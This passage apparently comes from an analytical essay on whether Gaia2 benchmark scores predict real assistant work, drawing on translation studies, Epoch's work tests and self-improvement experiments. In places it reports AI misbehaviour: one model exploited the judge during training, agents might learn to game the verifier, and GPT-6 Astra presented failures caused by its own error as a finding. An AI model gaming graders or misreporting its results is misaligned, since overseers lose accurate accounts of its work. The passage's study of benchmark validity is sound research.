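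Two other details make the agent's share look too high. The researchers' categories count a harmless slip and its correction as an agent failure, but the linguists who reviewed some of the runs blamed the grading for most of these cases. Five people checked 140 of the examining model's decisions and agreed with 128, but they were confirming or rejecting an existing label, so they probably agreed more often than they would have if they had judged independently.

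It can be hard to tell whether an agent failed because of bad translation or bad judgement. In one ambiguity scenario, the user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but the phone has two American contacts. In English, Claude noticed the conflict and asked about it in all three runs. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, where a noun doesn't have to show whether it is singular, Claude deleted both contacts every time. Caciolai and colleagues call this a translation defect, because the translated request no longer showed that the user meant only one contact. But people who speak these languages will make requests like this one, and a careful assistant would check before deleting two contacts.

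Translation alone can't explain why some models lost more points than others, because they all received the same translated scenarios. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B lost twice as many points as Claude, so much of its loss probably comes from the model. We don't know how much, because the detailed attribution covers only Claude.

### What the simulated phone leaves out

Changing the language left the rest of the phone as it was. Real assistants face several conditions that Gaia2 simplifies or omits.

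| Real use | Gaia2 |
|---|---|
| Screens, logins and layouts that change | 101 tools that the agent calls directly |
| Projects that last hours or days | At most 200 steps, and time scenarios that fit into five minutes |
| Emails written to trick the agent into harmful actions | Spam and random failures, but no attacks |
| Users who answer, object or change their minds | Ambiguity scenarios that end when the agent reports the problem |
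| Years of messages between real people | Messages that a language model wrote for invented people |

Each of these omissions weakens a different prediction. An agent that operates apps by tapping the screen can choose the right contact and still press the wrong button, so Gaia2's execution score would overstate how well it performs. A model that ignores spam on the noise split might still obey an email that pretends to come from the user's bank. The missing user replies matter most on the ambiguity split, because an agent can report a conflict clearly and then misunderstand the user's answer.

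Froger and colleagues argue that their platform can extend beyond the phone, since a customer-support or desktop environment requires only new tool definitions. That makes it easier to test whether scores transfer, but it isn't evidence that they do. Researchers could build ambiguity scenarios for a support desk, run the same models on both sets, and check whether the ambiguity score from the phone predicts the support-desk results better than the overall score does. The Gaia2 paper mentions the difficulty of closing the "sim2real" gap, a robotics term for the difference between performance in a simulation and in the real world.

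### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark results with performance on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on tasks Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each model attempted 11 tasks once, without human help and with about as much context as a new employee would get, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee.

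Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the two tied on work tasks. The mismatch was much larger for the next versions. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index with roughly equal scores. On Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

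The 17-point difference is imprecise if the November test was as small as October's, because two or three tasks could then account for much of it. No model met the employee standard on any task, so both models would have scored zero under Gaia2's all-or-nothing rule.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores can diverge from performance at work partly because developers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and sometimes train models for the benchmark. The failures Hong and colleagues describe would be hard for an automatic checker to catch. In one research task, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as an important finding about the models.

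The same two models ranked in the opposite order on another test of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though they considered it bad at software engineering. A single score for "real work" is therefore no more universal than a split score, and a buyer needs results from tasks like their own.

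Neither of these tests involves Gaia2, so they can't show how well its splits predict real work. But if a broad index can miss a 17-point difference at one research group, a split of 160 phone scenarios is unlikely to predict performance in general office work precisely. It may better predict performance in a similar product, such as an assistant that manages a calendar through tool calls. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 ranked in the same order on HiL-Bench as on Gaia2's ambiguity split, but this more direct comparison covered only those three models.

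### Learning the phone instead of the ability

Froger and colleagues built Gaia2 for training as well as testing. They expect future models trained with this kind of automatic reward to "eventually solve Gaia2". Its validation scenarios are public, so developers can train models on them. That training might make a model a better assistant, or it might teach the model habits that help only on Gaia2's simulated phone.

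Every request in the ambiguity split contains a problem and an instruction to report it, so a model could easily learn to treat the instruction as a sign that it must find something to report. Its score would rise, but it might be no better at finding a conflict when the user doesn't mention one.

Training on the execution split could teach an agent the worse habit of leaving its mistakes uncorrected. The verifier counts actions, so an agent that makes a mistake usually fails whether or not it corrects it. It would therefore have little reason to do so, although users would usually want it to. Models can also learn to exploit the judge, as one did in Meta's early training runs.

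The best evidence on how practice affects Gaia2 scores comes from a method that doesn't change the model's weights. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini attempt 244 execution and search scenarios on eight of the ten simulated phones. After each one, the model wrote down what had helped or gone wrong and turned it into a piece of advice, such as looking up people's email addresses in Contacts before writing to them. For each new scenario, a second model picked the 20 most relevant pieces of advice and added them to the agent's instructions.

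The researchers tested this on the other two phones, which had the same apps but different people, messages and events, so the agent couldn't succeed by remembering a phone's contents.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| Search | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| Average | 48.3 | 56.1 |

The agent mainly became more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. The share of scenarios it solved in all three attempts rose by 8.3 points on execution and 10.6 on search, while the share it solved at least once rose less. The search result is uncertain because it rests on 28 scenarios, with six more passes in 84 runs.

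Advice from past failures helped most on search, raising the score to 67.9, while advice from successes lowered it to 47.6. On execution, advice from successes worked slightly better than advice from failures. The agent may search better when it knows which approaches to avoid, and carry out changes better when it has a sequence of steps that worked.

These results show that knowing the environment can add about eight points to a split score without any change to the model. That is a real improvement for someone who will use the agent on this phone. But the new phones had the same tools and verifier as the old ones, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would search or act better elsewhere.

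Allard and colleagues also tried their method on τ²-bench, where the average success rate rose from 36.7% to 38.0%. In the telecom tasks, where the customer can use tools too, the share solved in all three attempts fell from 10% to zero. The advice came from τ²-bench's own training tasks, so these results test whether the method works on another benchmark, but not whether lessons from Gaia2 carry over.

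A proper transfer test would train an agent on Gaia2 and then give it tasks with other apps and a different grader. There is some reason for optimism, since in HiL-Bench's training experiment, practice on database tasks improved a model's questions in software tasks, and vice versa. If an agent gained ten points on Gaia2's ambiguity split and also asked better questions in AppWorld-UL, for example, we would have much better reason to believe that it had learned to handle ambiguity.

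### Two standards for a valid test

Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find faults in agent benchmarks. Caciolai and colleagues cite it as documenting such faults in widely used benchmarks. The checklist distinguishes task validity, which means that an agent can pass if and only if it has the ability being tested, from outcome validity, which means that the grader's verdict matches whether the agent did the task.

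In Gaia2, a pass is a more reliable indication of whether the agent did the task correctly than a failure is, because the verifier rarely passes bad work but sometimes fails work that people accept.

Task validity is the larger problem for forecasts. An agent that understands deadlines but generates text slowly can fail the time split, and one that looks for conflicts only when the user tells it to can pass the ambiguity split. The time score would then understate ability and the ambiguity score would overstate it, so no single correction would fix both.

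*Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review of language-model benchmarks, examines their construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the quality it claims to measure. It recommends that developers define that quality, use tasks that represent it and explain why the score supports their claim. Gaia2 has clear definitions and detailed guidelines for its annotators, but it is much less certain how well its tasks represent ordinary requests.

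The verifier accepts only one set of changes for each request, but unclear requests in real use often have several reasonable responses. If someone asks for "a table somewhere nice on Friday", one good assistant might book a favourite restaurant and mention that the booking can be cancelled, while another might first suggest three places. Gaia2's rules exclude requests like this, although responding to them is a large part of what people mean by handling ambiguity. Adding more scenarios that follow these rules would make the score more precise but no more representative.

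### What a narrow test can still do

A test can be useful even if its scores don't predict performance elsewhere. El Filali and Bedar distinguish measuring abilities from non-regression testing, in which developers check that a change hasn't broken their system. The absolute score matters little in non-regression testing. If a model's score drops 20 points after training on new data, the developers know to investigate, even if they disagree about what the test measures.

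Gaia2 suits this use because the phone starts in the same state every time and the marking rules stay fixed. A developer can run the old and new versions of an agent on the same 160 scenarios and count only those where the result changed. If *b* scenarios went from pass to fail and *c* from fail to pass, McNemar's test, which Caciolai and colleagues used to compare languages, gives

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

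Suppose 24 scenarios got worse and 10 got better. The test statistic is 5.8, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 37 got worse and 23 got better, the net loss would still be 14 scenarios, but the statistic would be only 3.3. So many changes in both directions suggest that the agent is erratic, and the developer should repeat the runs before concluding that the new version is worse.

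The translated benchmark is a good example of diagnosis. For each failed run, Caciolai and colleagues recorded the first verifier check that it failed. Outside English, Claude's failures from a wrong number of actions rose by 10.6 percentage points, and those from rejected messages rose by 6.2. Failures from wrong quantities or categories hardly changed. Claude also used 29.9% of its tool calls to change things, compared with 32.1% in English. A developer could start by checking for repeated saves and poorly worded replies, without having to decide whether the agent "handles ambiguity" in Japanese.

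This use has limits too. Claude Opus 4.7 already solves 95.6% of English search scenarios within three attempts, so that score has little room to improve. Developers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes the same 160 scenarios may also make changes that help only on those scenarios. Holding out two of the ten phones, as Allard and colleagues did, would catch changes that depend on particular contacts or messages. Developers would need a second benchmark to catch changes that depend on Gaia2's tools or verifier.
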